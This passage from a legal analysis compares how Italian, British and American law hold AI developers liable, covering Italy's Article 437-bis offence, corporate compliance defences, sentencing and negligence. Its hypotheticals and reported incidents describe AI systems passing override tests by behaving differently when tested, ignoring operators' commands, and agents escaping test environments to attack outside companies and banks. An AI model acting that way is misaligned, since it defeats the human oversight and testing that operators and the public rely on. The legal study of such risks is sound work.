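A further paragraph covers professional users of high-risk systems, who commit an offence only if they omit human oversight intentionally.

Human oversight means a person can monitor the system, recognise anomalies and, when necessary, correct its output or stop it, as Open's *In vigore il primo articolo del Codice penale sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2026) explains. The offence does not require anyone to be hurt. If an AI system controls traffic lights and its developer left out a safety measure, the offence is complete once the omission endangers drivers, even if no cars collide.

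The company's own liability comes from Article 25-vicies, which Decree 160 added to Decree 231. The fine is 600 to 1,000 units, or about €930,000 to €1.55 million at the highest unit value. A court can also suspend the company's licences, exclude it from public contracts and subsidies, or ban it from advertising. It cannot ban the company from doing business. According to Rinaldini's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2026), the government left out that sanction as disproportionate.

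The final text differs from the June 2026 draft in several ways. The draft treated professional users like developers, so they too could have committed the offence through gross negligence. It also put danger to public safety in the higher penalty band, which now covers only danger to national security. The draft required a "concrete" danger, but the published clause, as quoted in Libero.it's *Arriva il reato di intelligenza artificiale insicura* (2026), refers only to danger. That last change probably matters little, because a court must still find that the omission caused a danger, and Law 132 required a concrete one.

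Prosecutors may not be able to use the offence against developers yet. It punishes failing to adopt measures "prescribed" for high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for those systems to 2 December 2027 or, for some, 2 August 2028. Cyber Security 360's *IA, responsabilità penali e civili* (2026) concludes that the offence should not in principle apply before December 2027, since nobody can be punished for omitting something the law did not yet require. It adds that a judge might disagree.

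### Whether a model in training is a high-risk system

"High-risk" in Article 437-bis is a narrower and more ordinary idea than the catastrophic risk in a safety framework. The Criminal Code does not define it, so Rinaldini relies on Article 6 of the AI Act. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that EU law requires an outside body to assess before sale. It is also high-risk if its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers areas such as critical infrastructure, recruitment, policing and the courts, unless it poses no significant risk in practice. In a European Commission example given in Open, a system that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk, but one that only analyses traffic flows is not.

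A general-purpose model in training usually has no high-risk use yet. The activities covered by Article 437-bis include training a high-risk system, though the headline of Domani's *Ecco nuovo reato in materia di "addestramento" dei sistemi di Ia* (2026) mentions training without that limit. According to Cyber Security 360's *EU AI Act* (2026), whether a system is high-risk depends on its declared purpose and context, not its underlying technology.

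The structure of the AI Act supports the same conclusion. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which require the makers of the most capable ones to assess and reduce "systemic risks". These duties are much closer to the subject of a safety framework, but Article 437-bis does not apply to them. Article 2 of the Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Law 132 states that it creates no duties for general-purpose models beyond those in the Act.

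On the most likely reading, a developer who skips a biological-weapons evaluation on an unreleased model does not commit this offence, however dangerous the omission. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would also have fallen outside the offence, because it came from agents that were being tested and happened before the article took effect.

The offence covers a developer that sells a product with a high-risk use, such as a recruitment tool or a control system for a power grid. If another company builds such a product on the developer's model, the AI Act generally puts the high-risk duties on that company. A prosecutor might argue that an assistant sold with no restriction on its use is also intended for high-risk uses. That argument would be difficult to make in a criminal court, which may not extend an offence beyond its wording.

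### Developers outside Italy

A developer with its headquarters abroad can still be liable. The AI Act covers companies outside the EU that offer AI services there, and Decree 231 covers foreign companies that operate in Italy. Under Article 6 of the Criminal Code, Italian courts can try an offence if any part of the conduct, or its consequence, occurred in Italy. An omission in a San Francisco office that endangers people in Milan would therefore be punishable in Italy, provided the courts accept that a danger counts as a consequence under Article 6. If the developer had never offered the system in the EU and nobody used its output there, the AI Act would have required no measures for it to omit.

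Unnamed industry observers cited in Decode39's *AI, Italy goes criminal* complain that companies could face criminal charges in Italy before the EU has settled the technical standards. They also worry that executives could be held personally liable. One source pointed to the final conviction of Mauro Moretti, the former head of Italy's state railways, over the 2009 rail disaster in Viareggio.

The practical risk to the company itself depends on how much business it does in Italy. A ban on public contracts is serious for a developer that sells to Italian hospitals and ministries but has almost no effect on one that does not.

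### Civil claims under the same decree

Decree 160 also makes it easier for injured people to sue, whether or not the company is exempt from criminal liability. The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in February 2025. Cyber Security 360 describes the Italian rules as an attempt to prevent the resulting gap in protection.

Under Article 17 of the decree, claimants first present facts that make their case plausible, including a link between the system's output and the harm. They can then ask the judge to order the defendant, or anyone else who has it, to produce specific evidence of how the system worked, such as event logs, risk-management records and technical documentation. If the defendant disobeys, the judge can weigh the refusal as evidence against the defendant, according to Studio Cataldi's *IA* (2026). The draft also contained safeguards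 for trade secrets, as Technology's Legal Edge (2026) notes.

If harm follows a breach of an AI Act duty, the court presumes that the breach caused it unless the defendant proves otherwise. Even certified compliance with the Act does not automatically rule out liability. The claimant can also sue the defendant's insurer directly, up to the limit of the policy.

A developer that breaks its own safety framework triggers this presumption only if the AI Act required the same safeguard. But Studio Cataldi describes the presumption as covering duties under the AI Act generally. If the courts read it that way, a developer could face the presumption for breaching the duties on general-purpose models, even though the criminal offence in Article 437-bis does not cover them.

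### Testing the exemption on a hypothetical developer

Suppose that in 2028 an American developer sells an Italian city a traffic-light system built on its frontier model. The developer has a safety committee that reviews test results, and its published safety framework forbids the release of any system that controls physical infrastructure until testers have shown that a human operator can override it. The AI Act also requires human oversight of such systems. The executive who runs the infrastructure division knows the override has not passed its test, but she releases the system anyway because the contract penalises late delivery. Weeks later the system shows green to two crossing roads, and the operators cannot stop it for several minutes. Drivers brake in time and nobody is hurt.

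The executive has committed the offence, because she deliberately left out a prescribed oversight measure and put lives in danger. She runs a division with financial and functional independence, so she counts as a senior person, and she acted in the company's interest by avoiding the penalty for delay. The company is liable unless it meets the conditions in Article 6 of Decree 231. Article 437-bis is too new to have produced case law, so the analysis below is based on the wording of Decree 231 and the Impregilo rulings on how to judge a compliance model.

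The developer can easily show that it adopted its framework before the offence. Showing that the framework was suitable for preventing this kind of offence is harder, because one executive could release the system without the test. A suitable procedure might require someone outside her division to confirm the test result, and block the release until they did. The court would also look at earlier releases. If the division had already shipped three systems with untested overrides and nobody had objected, the company had not effectively implemented its rule.

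The safety committee would count as a supervisory body only if it had autonomous powers of initiative and control. A committee that sees only what the divisions choose to send it cannot start an inquiry of its own. If the committee approves releases, it takes part in the decisions that a supervisory body is supposed to check.

On these facts, the defence fails most clearly because there was no fraud. The executive used powers that came with her job and deceived nobody inside the company, which under the 2014 Impregilo ruling is an abuse of power rather than fraud. The developer's lawyers would cite the 2022 ruling, which treated bypassing the compliance model's procedure as fraud. Their argument would be stronger if she had avoided the committee's review than if she had attended it and overruled everyone.

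The last condition, that the supervisory body did not neglect its job, can conflict with the fraud condition. Suppose the committee discovered the missing test and objected in writing to the board, which allowed the release anyway. The committee did its job, but nobody was deceived, and the release now looks like company policy. This leaves the company in a worse position than if someone had skilfully deceived the committee.

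Other versions of the facts lead to different results.

| Change in the facts | Effect on the exemption |
|---|---|
| The executive alters the test report so that the committee believes the override worked | She deceived the company's own controls, which satisfies even the strict 2014 definition of fraud. The company could win if its procedure was otherwise sound and the committee made reasonable checks |
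| Nobody evades anything, because each team assumes that another has run the test | There is no fraud, so on the wording of Article 6 the company cannot be exempt if a senior person was grossly negligent. The confusion also suggests that the framework was unsuitable |
| The executive conceals the result, and the committee had no right to see the original test data | There was fraud, but the committee lacked real powers of control. The company would have to argue that access to the data would not have prevented the release |
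| An engineer under the executive skips the test against instructions | Article 7 applies. The company does not need to prove fraud and is not liable if it had a suitable model and implemented it effectively |

Impregilo won with a similar argument, because vetting a chairman's statements is a manager's job. The argument would be less convincing for an AI developer, because a test result exists before the release and a supervisor can check it without deciding what the company should sell.

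Negligence causes a more general difficulty, because people who forget a test rarely deceive anyone about it. A court that strictly required fraudulent evasion could therefore almost never exempt a company for a senior person's negligent offence. Italy already has this problem with fatal accidents at work. Confindustria's guidelines accept that fraudulent evasion is incompatible with negligence, and instead require a breach of the model that occurred despite proper supervision. A court could take the same approach to Article 437-bis.

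Much would also depend on when negligence counts as gross. *AI*, an Il Sole 24 Ore article about the draft, predicted that judges would borrow from medical cases and consider the person's role, the testing done and how new the technology was. Rinaldini warns that even diligent companies have trouble predicting what a complex system will do, and that too broad a reading would amount to liability without fault.

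### What a safety framework lacks as a compliance model

The hypothetical favoured the developer by assuming that its framework had a rule that fitted the offence. A framework aimed at biological weapons and large cyberattacks might have no rule about traffic lights. Developers write such frameworks by starting with severe harms and working back to the model capabilities that could cause them. To write a compliance model, a company instead starts with the list of predicate offences and identifies who in the company could commit each one, and in the course of what work.

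For the new offence, Rinaldini advises starting with an inventory of the AI systems the company designs, trains, sells or uses, and classifying each under the AI Act. A company that finds no high-risk system may only need to document that conclusion. A frontier developer would also have to map the older computer crimes and a second AI offence, the harmful distribution of deepfakes without the subject's consent. Decree 160 also made the deepfake offence a predicate offence, with a fine of 200 to 700 units.

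The next gap is in who receives test results. A framework typically sends them to the people who decide on releases. Decree 231 requires staff to inform the supervisory body as well, so that it does not have to rely on those people for information. In the traffic example, the testers might have to tell it about any failed or missing override test within a day, without being asked. California's SB 53 gives some protection to employees who report dangers, but this is weaker than requiring them to report.

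Frameworks also seldom set out how the company will discipline staff, such as a manager who skips an evaluation, although they do state what it will do about a dangerous model. SB 53 does not include staff discipline among the ten subjects a framework must cover. A compliance model needs a disciplinary system, and that system must apply to senior executives if it is to prevent offences by them.

Some parts of a framework would carry over well. Cyber Security 360 suggests that a company ask who can approve a high-risk system for use, whether anyone must verify the safety measures first, and whether it can trace who did so. A developer that has clearly defined who makes such decisions and keeps good release records can already answer many of these questions. It could build an internal compliance model around the tests and thresholds in its framework, adding the offence map, the reporting duties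 and the penalties for staff. Publishing the framework would not help the defence, because Decree 231 does not require a model to be public.

### When the AI system gets round the controls

Now suppose the override did pass its test, but only because the system behaved differently under test conditions. In live operation, the system ignored the operators' commands. No person concealed anything, and the testers sincerely reported that the override worked.

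Under Italian law, there is no offender in this case unless a person was at fault. The senior people and subordinates in Article 5 of Decree 231 are human beings. If the staff adopted every prescribed measure and could not reasonably have expected the behaviour, nobody committed the offence and the company does not need an exemption. Article 8 allows a court to hold a company liable without identifying the individual offender. Rinaldini thinks this could matter for AI, where suppliers, developers and users all contribute to how a system works. But Article 8 only removes the need to identify the person, so a court still cannot treat the AI system as the offender.

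The exemption becomes relevant if a person was grossly negligent and the system was also deceptive. For example, a manager might have released the system without further checks after testers saw signs that it could recognise a test. The company might then argue that the system had fraudulently evaded the company's controls. No Italian court has decided such a case, but the argument should fail on the wording of Article 6, which requires that the people who committed the offence did so by fraudulently evading the company's organisational model. The manager did not deceive anyone, and the system did not commit an offence, even though it misled the testers.

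The developer's best reply would be that the fraud condition exists to separate an individual's crime from the company's policy, and a company misled by its own system did not choose the outcome either. This is at least arguable, because Italian courts can sometimes extend a rule by analogy in a defendant's favour. One objection is that fraud implies the kind of intention the law attributes to people. Another is that the system is the product the controls exist to contain, whereas a dishonest executive is someone the company had to trust with authority. Counting the system's evasion as fraud would also make the condition easiest to meet for the developers with the least controllable systems.

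There is a stronger case for considering the system's behaviour when the court decides whether anyone was negligent. De Blasis, writing about employers' liability for workplace accidents, sees a need to limit the employer's fault when an intelligent agent acts unpredictably. Law 132's instruction to consider the actual level of control also supports this view. The developer would still have to show that the behaviour was unpredictable, which is difficult if its framework lists evasion of oversight among the risks it tests for. Its best evidence would be records showing that it had looked for such behaviour with the best methods available at the time and found none.

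The system's evasion can also involve fraud by a person. If the manager learned that the system was defeating the override test and hid this from the supervisory body, or had engineers train the system to pass the test, the company could rely on that deception just as it could on a falsified report.

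## How British and American criminal law treat compliance programmes

Britain and the United States both reward companies for running compliance programmes, but neither offers a general exemption like Italy's. In Britain, good procedures are a defence to a few economic crimes. American federal courts do not accept them as a defence. However, prosecutors consider them when deciding whether to charge a company, and judges consider them when setting the fine.

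### The British offences of failing to prevent a crime

Under section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offence if a person associated with it bribes someone to win business or a business advantage for the company. The prosecutor need not show that any director knew about the bribe. The company has a defence if it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had "adequate procedures" designed to prevent such bribery. This is an affirmative defence, as in Article 6 of Italy's Decree 231.

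An associated person is anyone who performs services for the company or on its behalf, such as an employee, an agent or a subsidiary. The Act also covers foreign companies that do part of their business in the UK. An American developer with a London office could therefore commit the offence if its consultant paid a bribe in a third country.

Parliament applied the same pattern to the facilitation of tax evasion in 2017 and to fraud in 2023. The fraud offence, in section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, took effect on 1 September 2025, according to Birketts' *New failure to prevent fraud*. It applies only to large organisations, those that meet at least two of three tests: turnover above £36 million, assets above £18 million, and more than 250 employees. The person who commits the fraud must have intended to benefit the company or a client they were serving on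 its behalf. The company can be liable even if its managers did not order the fraud or know about it, as the Home Office's *Offence of failure to prevent fraud introduced by ECCTA* explains.

The company has a defence if it proves that it had the prevention procedures that could reasonably be expected in the circumstances, or that none could reasonably be expected. If the test is whether procedures were "adequate", they can seem to fail it just because they didn't stop a bribe, and the word "reasonable" avoids this problem. A House of Lords committee concluded in 2019 that "adequate" should not mean anything stricter than "reasonable".

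These defences have fewer formal conditions than the Italian one. A company needs no supervisory body and does not have to show that the offender fraudulently evaded its procedures. Government guidance on both offences covers the same six subjects: risk assessment, proportionate procedures, commitment from top management, checks on business partners, communication and training, and monitoring. The jury decides whether the company did enough, and the guidance does not bind it.

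### The Skansen trial

A jury first considered the bribery defence in 2018, at the trial of Skansen Interiors, an office refurbishment company with about 30 staff. Qureshi, Fernandez and Wilkinson give a detailed but not neutral account, because their law firm defended the company, in *The Jury is Out on Compliance in the First Test*.

In 2013 Skansen won two London contracts worth £6 million in total. It then paid £10,000 to a project manager at the firm running the tender, through a company that sent invoices for services it never provided. When a new chief executive arrived in January 2014, the managing director told him that the arrangement was legitimate and that another £29,000 was due. The chief executive opened an investigation and introduced an anti-bribery policy. The managing director agreed to follow it, then tried to pay the £29,000 a few days later. Skansen stopped the payment,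 dismissed him and reported the matter to the police. He later pleaded guilty to bribery.

Skansen's lawyers argued that a company working from one open-plan room did not need elaborate controls, and that staff did not need a policy to tell them bribery was wrong. The company had general policies on honest dealing, including one displayed on the office walls. Several people had to approve an invoice before the company paid it, and its contracts prohibited bribery. The lawyers also pointed out that these controls had stopped the largest payment.

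The prosecution replied that Skansen had almost no records from the time of the offence showing that it had tried to prevent bribery. It had not checked whether staff had read its policies, put anyone in charge of preventing bribery or responded to the new Act. The jury convicted. Skansen had stopped trading and had no assets, so the judge imposed an absolute discharge, which is a conviction without punishment.

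The verdict sets no precedent on what counts as adequate, because juries do not give reasons. But it suggests that good values and ordinary financial controls are a weak defence without measures aimed at the particular offence. A company accused of failing to prevent fraud might have the same difficulty if its main evidence was that its staff cared about doing the right thing.

### Why these defences do not cover harm done by a model

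A safety framework would not help a developer under either Act, because the harms it addresses are outside both offences. If a model gave a terrorist usable instructions for making a pathogen, or an agent under test broke into a hospital's network, that would not be bribery or one of the fraud offences listed in the 2023 Act, such as false accounting. Both Acts also require an associated person to commit the underlying offence, and an AI agent is not a person in British law, which recognises only human beings and legal entities such as companies.

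Ministers can add to the list of fraud offences, but only offences of dishonesty, offences similar in character to the original ones, and certain money laundering offences. Unauthorised access to a computer does not require dishonesty, so extending the defence to it would probably take a new Act.

A developer could still commit the fraud offence through what its staff say about safety. If a sales director wins a contract with a bank by lying that the company has completed every test in its framework, that could be fraud by false representation. The company would then need to show that it had reasonable procedures for checking what staff told customers, and even excellent testing for biological weapons risks would not be a defence.

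The closest thing to a compliance defence for physical harm is in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Under section 3, an employer must run its business so that it does not expose the public to risks to health or safety, so far as is reasonably practicable. Breaching this duty is a crime even if nobody has committed another offence, and the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. A developer could use its test records to help prove this. However, it is unclear whether the duty covers what a general-purpose model writes, or what it does on someone else's computer.

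### British companies and the crimes of senior managers

While Parliament was creating these defences, it also made it easier to convict companies without them. Courts traditionally attributed a crime to a company only if the offender was its "directing mind and will", which usually meant a board member. In December 2023 Parliament added a wider test for economic crimes, and section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended it to all offences from 29 June 2026. Under the section, as quoted by the law firm WFW, a company commits an offence if a senior manager commits it while "acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority". Mondaq notes that the older test still applies as well.

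A senior manager is anyone with a significant role in running, or deciding how to run, the whole or a substantial part of the organisation. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) suggests this could include heads of business divisions and senior project managers, so a frontier developer's head of model testing might well qualify. The crime does not have to benefit the company, so a company could in principle be guilty of a fraud in which a senior manager stole from it.

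A company cannot use a good compliance programme as a defence. According to Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026), the programme matters only when prosecutors decide whether prosecution is in the public interest. Their guidance lists an effective programme as a factor against prosecution, along with self-reporting and the offender having acted alone.

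For most of the newly covered offences, prosecutors cannot offer a deferred prosecution agreement, under which they suspend a charge while the company pays a penalty and reforms. Slaughter and May expect that prosecutors may be more cautious when they must either prosecute fully or do nothing. Both law firms noted in 2026 that prosecutors had not yet brought a case under the 2023 version of the test.

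The section still requires a manager who has committed an offence. Under section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person who causes an unauthorised act on a computer must know that it is unauthorised and be at least reckless about the damage. A manager who starts a test in what she believes is a sealed environment does not know that an agent will attack an outside company. A prosecutor would have a better case if the manager restarted the test after learning that agents had escaped the environment.

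### How American law attributes an employee's crime

American federal law attributes crimes to companies more readily, because the offender can be any employee. The Supreme Court took this rule from civil law in 1909, when it upheld a railway's conviction for paying illegal rebates to sugar shippers. In civil law, a company could already owe damages for what its agents did against its express orders, according to Justia's summary of the case. Under the rule, known as respondeat superior ("let the master answer"), the prosecutor must prove that an employee or other agent committed the crime within the scope of their job and at least partly to benefit the company.

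In American law, a company can be liable for an employee's crime regardless of the employee's seniority. The Third Circuit's *United States v. Armour & Co* (1948) mostly concerned salesmen who had broken regulations in their routine work, and the court relied on an earlier opinion that drew no distinction between officers and other agents. Italy and Britain have special rules for senior people because it seems unfair to treat every employee's crime as the company's own. American courts leave that concern mainly to prosecutors.

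The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Hilton Hotels Corporation* (1972) shows how little a company's own rules count in court. Despite the name, the appeal came from another hotel chain, Western International Hotels. Businesses in Portland, Oregon, had formed an association to attract conventions, and asked suppliers to give it 1% of their sales to member hotels. According to LexPlug's *United States v. Hilton Hotels Corp*, the hotels agreed to favour suppliers who paid. Prosecutors charged the agreement as an illegal boycott of suppliers who did not pay.

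Western's managers had told the purchasing agent at its Portland hotel not to take part. He threatened a supplier anyway, and testified that he had disobeyed out of personal anger at the supplier's representative. The trial judge told the jury that a company is responsible for what employees do within the scope of their jobs, even if it is "contrary to the corporation's stated policies", as quoted in CaseBriefsCo's *United States v. Hilton Hotels Corp*. The jury convicted Western, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict.

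The appeal court added that a company could not escape liability by giving general instructions without enforcing them by means that matched the obvious risks. Defence lawyers have used this remark to argue that a company which did enforce its instructions should not be liable. In *United States v. Ionia Management* (2009), the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit rejected a version of that argument.

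Ionia was a Greek company that managed a tanker. The crew used a hose to bypass the ship's pollution controls and pump oily waste into the sea, then falsified the log that they had to show the US Coast Guard. Business groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, urged the court to make prosecutors prove that a company had lacked effective policies for preventing crime. The judges accepted that a compliance programme could help a jury decide whether an employee had acted within the scope of the job, but refused to make its absence a separate element for the prosecution to prove. Seven years later, the majority of Spain's Supreme Court accepted much the same argument as the business groups had made, under Spanish law.

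If an engineer at an American AI developer hacks a rival to get training data for the company's next model, the company could therefore be guilty too, even if its safety framework prohibited such hacking.

### Charging decisions and settlements

Federal prosecutors have wide discretion over whether to charge a company, and the Justice Department's manual tells them to consider its compliance programme. They assess the programme as it was at the time of the offence and as it is when they decide whether to charge. A company can therefore improve its position by strengthening its programme after the crime, as it can to a lesser extent in Italy.

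Prosecutors may drop the case, sign a non-prosecution agreement, or file a charge and defer it while the company meets agreed conditions. The company's compliance programme can affect this choice, the size of the penalty they ask for, and whether they insist on an independent monitor to supervise the company afterwards. A company that reports its own offence, cooperates fully and corrects the cause has the best chance of avoiding a charge. But if prosecutors find a developer's programme unconvincing, the developer has no right to leniency that it can enforce in court.

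### What a programme is worth at sentencing

For many federal offences, including computer fraud, the US Sentencing Guidelines give judges a formula for fining companies. The base fine is the largest of three sums: an amount from a table based on the seriousness of the offence, the company's gain from it, and the loss the company caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The judge then works out the company's culpability score and multiplies the base fine by the two multipliers for that score to get a minimum and a maximum fine.

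Every company starts with a score of 5. An effective compliance programme subtracts three points, which lowers the multipliers from 1.0 and 2.0 to 0.4 and 0.8. The table applies the formula to a base fine of $20 million.

| Circumstances | Score | Multipliers | Fine range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustments | 5 | 1.0–2.0 | $20–40 million |
| Effective compliance programme | 2 | 0.4–0.8 | $8–16 million |
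| No effective programme, but the company promptly reported the offence, cooperated fully and accepted responsibility | 0 | 0.05–0.2 | $1–4 million |
| No effective programme, and a top executive took part in a company with 1,000 to 4,999 employees | 9 | 1.8–3.6 | $36–72 million |

The programme saves the company $12 million at the bottom of the range and $24 million at the top. Prompt reporting with full cooperation reduces the fine more, because it takes five points off the score. In this example, a company that has earned that five-point reduction gains nothing more from its programme, because the multipliers stop falling at a score of 0. The guidelines are advisory, so a judge may impose a different fine within the statutory limits.

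Some companies cannot claim the three points even if they have a programme:

- A company loses them if it unreasonably delayed reporting the offence after learning of it.
- It generally loses them if a top executive, a senior manager of a unit with at least 200 employees, or someone responsible for running the programme took part in the offence, condoned it or deliberately ignored it.
- If a less senior manager with substantial authority was involved in one of those ways, the judge presumes that the programme was ineffective unless the company shows otherwise.

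Under an exception to the last two rules, the company can keep the reduction if the people running the programme report directly to the board or one of its committees, none of them was involved in the offence, the programme discovered it before outsiders did or were likely to, and the company promptly reported it. A frontier developer whose safety team answers only to the head of product would therefore have a weaker case if that person committed the crime.

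Judges have almost never granted the reduction. In a 2022 review of thirty years of sentencing, the US Sentencing Commission found that only 11 of 4,946 organisations had received it. Nearly 90% of offenders had no programme. The figures exclude organisations whose programmes persuaded prosecutors not to charge them, so they may understate how much programmes matter overall.

### How the Justice Department evaluates a programme

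Prosecutors judge programmes using the Criminal Division's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, which is organised around three questions:

- **Is the programme well designed?** Prosecutors look at whether the company identified its own risks and wrote policies, training and reporting channels to suit them.
- **Does it have enough resources and authority to work?** They examine its budget, the seniority and independence of its staff, and whether managers respect it.
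- **Does it work in practice?** They look at how the company tested the programme, what it found, how it investigated misconduct, and whether it corrected the causes.

A developer with a detailed framework could do well on the first question and still fail the other two. For example, its policy might require staff to halt testing if an agent escapes. Prosecutors would want to know whether the person on duty at night could stop the test, and what happened the last time an agent escaped. If several earlier escapes had led to no changes, a well-written policy would help little.

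The September 2024 edition added questions about AI. Prosecutors now ask how a company assesses AI's effect on its ability to comply with criminal law, and whether it manages AI risks within its wider risk management. They also ask what it does to prevent unintended consequences and deliberate or reckless misuse, including by insiders. The company should be able to show how it checks that the technology works as intended, what standard of human decision-making it measures the technology against, and who is accountable for the results.

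These questions apply to any company that uses AI, from a bank with a chatbot to a frontier developer. They include no capability thresholds or minimum tests for biological or cyber risks. A developer could use its safety framework to answer several of them well, but prosecutors would weigh the framework alongside all the other evidence.

### When an AI agent does the act

The American rule on attribution requires a human agent to commit a crime. An AI agent is not an agent in this legal sense. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American law that judges often consult, describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. If an engineer tells an AI agent to break into a rival's servers, he has committed the crime with a tool, and his employer is liable under the usual rule.

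An intrusion that nobody ordered is a harder case. The main federal hacking statute generally applies only when someone intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Some offences require only recklessness about the resulting damage, but the access must still be intentional. An engineer who starts a cyber test inside a supposedly isolated environment does not intend the agent to enter someone else's system, so there is generally no hacking offence to attribute to the developer.

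Prosecutors might try to combine what different employees knew. In a 1987 case about the Bank of New England, which had failed to report large cash withdrawals, a federal appeals court let the jury attribute the combined knowledge of several employees to the bank. A prosecutor could similarly argue that one team at a developer knew the test environment leaked while another knew that its agents were attacking outside targets. This would help to prove what the company knew, but it would do less to prove intent, because it is not obvious that a company has a criminal purpose when none of those employees had one.

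Earlier incidents could make a claim of surprise less credible. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in tests while publicly reporting only 27 incidents, according to Infobae's *Arizona abrió una investigación penal contra OpenAI por agentes de IA* (2026). If the allegation is true, it would be useful evidence of recklessness, but knowing that agents sometimes escape is different from intending them to attack a particular company.

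The security technologist Bruce Schneier thinks that whoever releases an AI agent should be responsible for the harm it causes, just as a dog's owner is responsible for a bite. "You can't say 'not my fault, the dog went rogue'", he told the Daily Caller News Foundation, in *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*. The comparison suits civil liability, which can apply without intent. Criminal law usually requires intent, although legislatures can make exceptions. In Britain, for instance, the owner of a dog that is dangerously out of control can commit an offence without having intended or expected the dog to behave that way. A legislature could create a similar offence for AI agents and include a defence for developers that had taken proper precautions.

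State officials have so far mostly avoided the problem by focusing on what the developer itself did. After the Hugging Face attack, they complained in a letter to OpenAI that the company had failed to confirm that its test environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026, *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*). Later that month, Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether it had broken consumer protection law (Gold, 2026, *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*). Neither approach requires proof that an employee wanted an agent to attack anyone.

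### Arizona's criminal investigation

On 18 November 2026, two days after California sued OpenAI, Arizona Attorney General Kris Mayes announced a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies over the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents". Her office is investigating whether someone is still breaking state law, according to NDTV's *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents*. Mayes would not name the other companies or the Arizona banks her office had contacted. She has not announced any charges, and Infobae notes that no details have emerged about what the agents did inside the banks or about any affected customers.

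The investigation is separate from a civil suit that Mayes filed against OpenAI on 14 October. In the suit, she alleges that ChatGPT has hidden design features that make it excessively agreeable and attract minors, in breach of the state's consumer fraud law.

If Mayes brings charges, she will face a narrower rule of attribution than the federal one. Under section 13-305 of Arizona's criminal code, a company generally commits a serious offence only if its directors or a senior manager took part in the conduct, authorised it or recklessly tolerated it. Exceptions include offences that consist of failing to perform a specific legal duty. Prosecutors might prove reckless tolerance with incident reports that senior managers received before allowing the work to continue. A developer could respond with records showing that its senior managers had stopped the tests and fixed the problem. Those records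 would be evidence against the charge, even though the compliance programme is not itself a defence.

Prosecutors would also have to show that the agents lacked permission. Some American banks have detected AI agents trying to enter customers' accounts with login details the customers had given them, according to Arab48's *أريزونا تحقّق جنائيًا* (2026). The banks have trouble telling whether an agent is following a customer's instructions or acting on its own. Mayes has not said whether her investigation concerns such incidents. If it does, the developers could argue that the customers had authorised the access, and prosecutors would have to show that the bank's refusal or the limits of the customer's instructions made it illegal.

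## Safety frameworks as evidence in civil lawsuits

People harmed by an AI system can sue its developer without proving a crime, whatever Arizona's prosecutors decide. In most of these lawsuits, no statute sets the legal effect of a safety framework, and either side can use the framework as evidence.

### How a court sets reasonable care

In a negligence case, the claimant must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused them harm. To decide what was reasonable, a court or jury generally considers how likely the harm was, how serious it would be, and how burdensome it would have been to prevent.

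The American judge Learned Hand turned this into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant who failed to take a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose an AI agent has a 5% chance of escaping its test environment, and an escape would do $100 million of damage. Isolating the environment would cost the developer $2 million and cut the chance to 1%. The expected loss would fall from $5 million to $1 million. That $4 million saving exceeds the cost of isolation, so a developer that skips it is negligent. If the developer isolates the environment and an agent escapes anyway, the developer has taken reasonable care and owes nothing, unless another worthwhile precaution was available.

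Courts rarely have figures like these and rely instead on documents and expert witnesses, so a framework can matter a great deal. A developer's risk assessments might show that it took the risk of an escape seriously and had good reason to think one unlikely. They might also show that its staff recommended better isolation and that managers refused to pay for it.

### Following what other companies do

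A developer will often argue that its precautions matched those of its competitors. Judge Learned Hand considered this kind of argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs left Virginia, towing coal barges north. Radio stations broadcast storm warnings, and other tugs heard them and took shelter. The two tugs had no working receivers and sailed on, and two barges sank off New Jersey. Only one towing company supplied its tugs with radios, so the owners could say they had done what most of the industry did.

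Hand held them liable anyway, because a radio cost little and could save a barge and its crew. He wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2010), a summary of American law on civil wrongs, gives the modern rule in section 13. Following an industry's custom is evidence of reasonable care, and departing from it in a way that increases risk is evidence of negligence, but neither is conclusive.

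Frontier AI has too few companies to have clear customs. Around a dozen publish frameworks, and the contents differ. If one developer monitors every test agent and the others check only samples, the others can truthfully say that sampling is normal. But a claimant suing one of them can cite the stricter developer's framework as evidence that full monitoring was available and affordable, as the barge owners could point to the tugs with radios.

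Section 16 applies much the same rule to compliance with a statute. A company that complied may still have been negligent if a reasonable company would have done more, although a court cannot fault it for omitting a precaution that the law prohibited. Violating a safety statute has a stronger effect. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, courts presume negligence if the violation caused the kind of harm the statute was meant to prevent, to someone it was meant to protect. Since SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, a claimant could argue that breaching one triggers this presumption, but courts have not yet decided whether it does.

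### When a developer breaks its own rules

A developer's failure to follow its own framework can help a claimant even without SB 53. The developer will struggle to call an agent's escape from a test unforeseeable if the framework lists that risk, or to call continuous monitoring impractical if the framework prescribes it.

American courts disagree about how far a defendant's own safety rules can be used as evidence. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), which concerned a collision with a police car on an emergency call, California's Supreme Court allowed an employer's safety rules as evidence of what due care requires. Such rules are not conclusive, because an employer may demand more of its staff than the law does.

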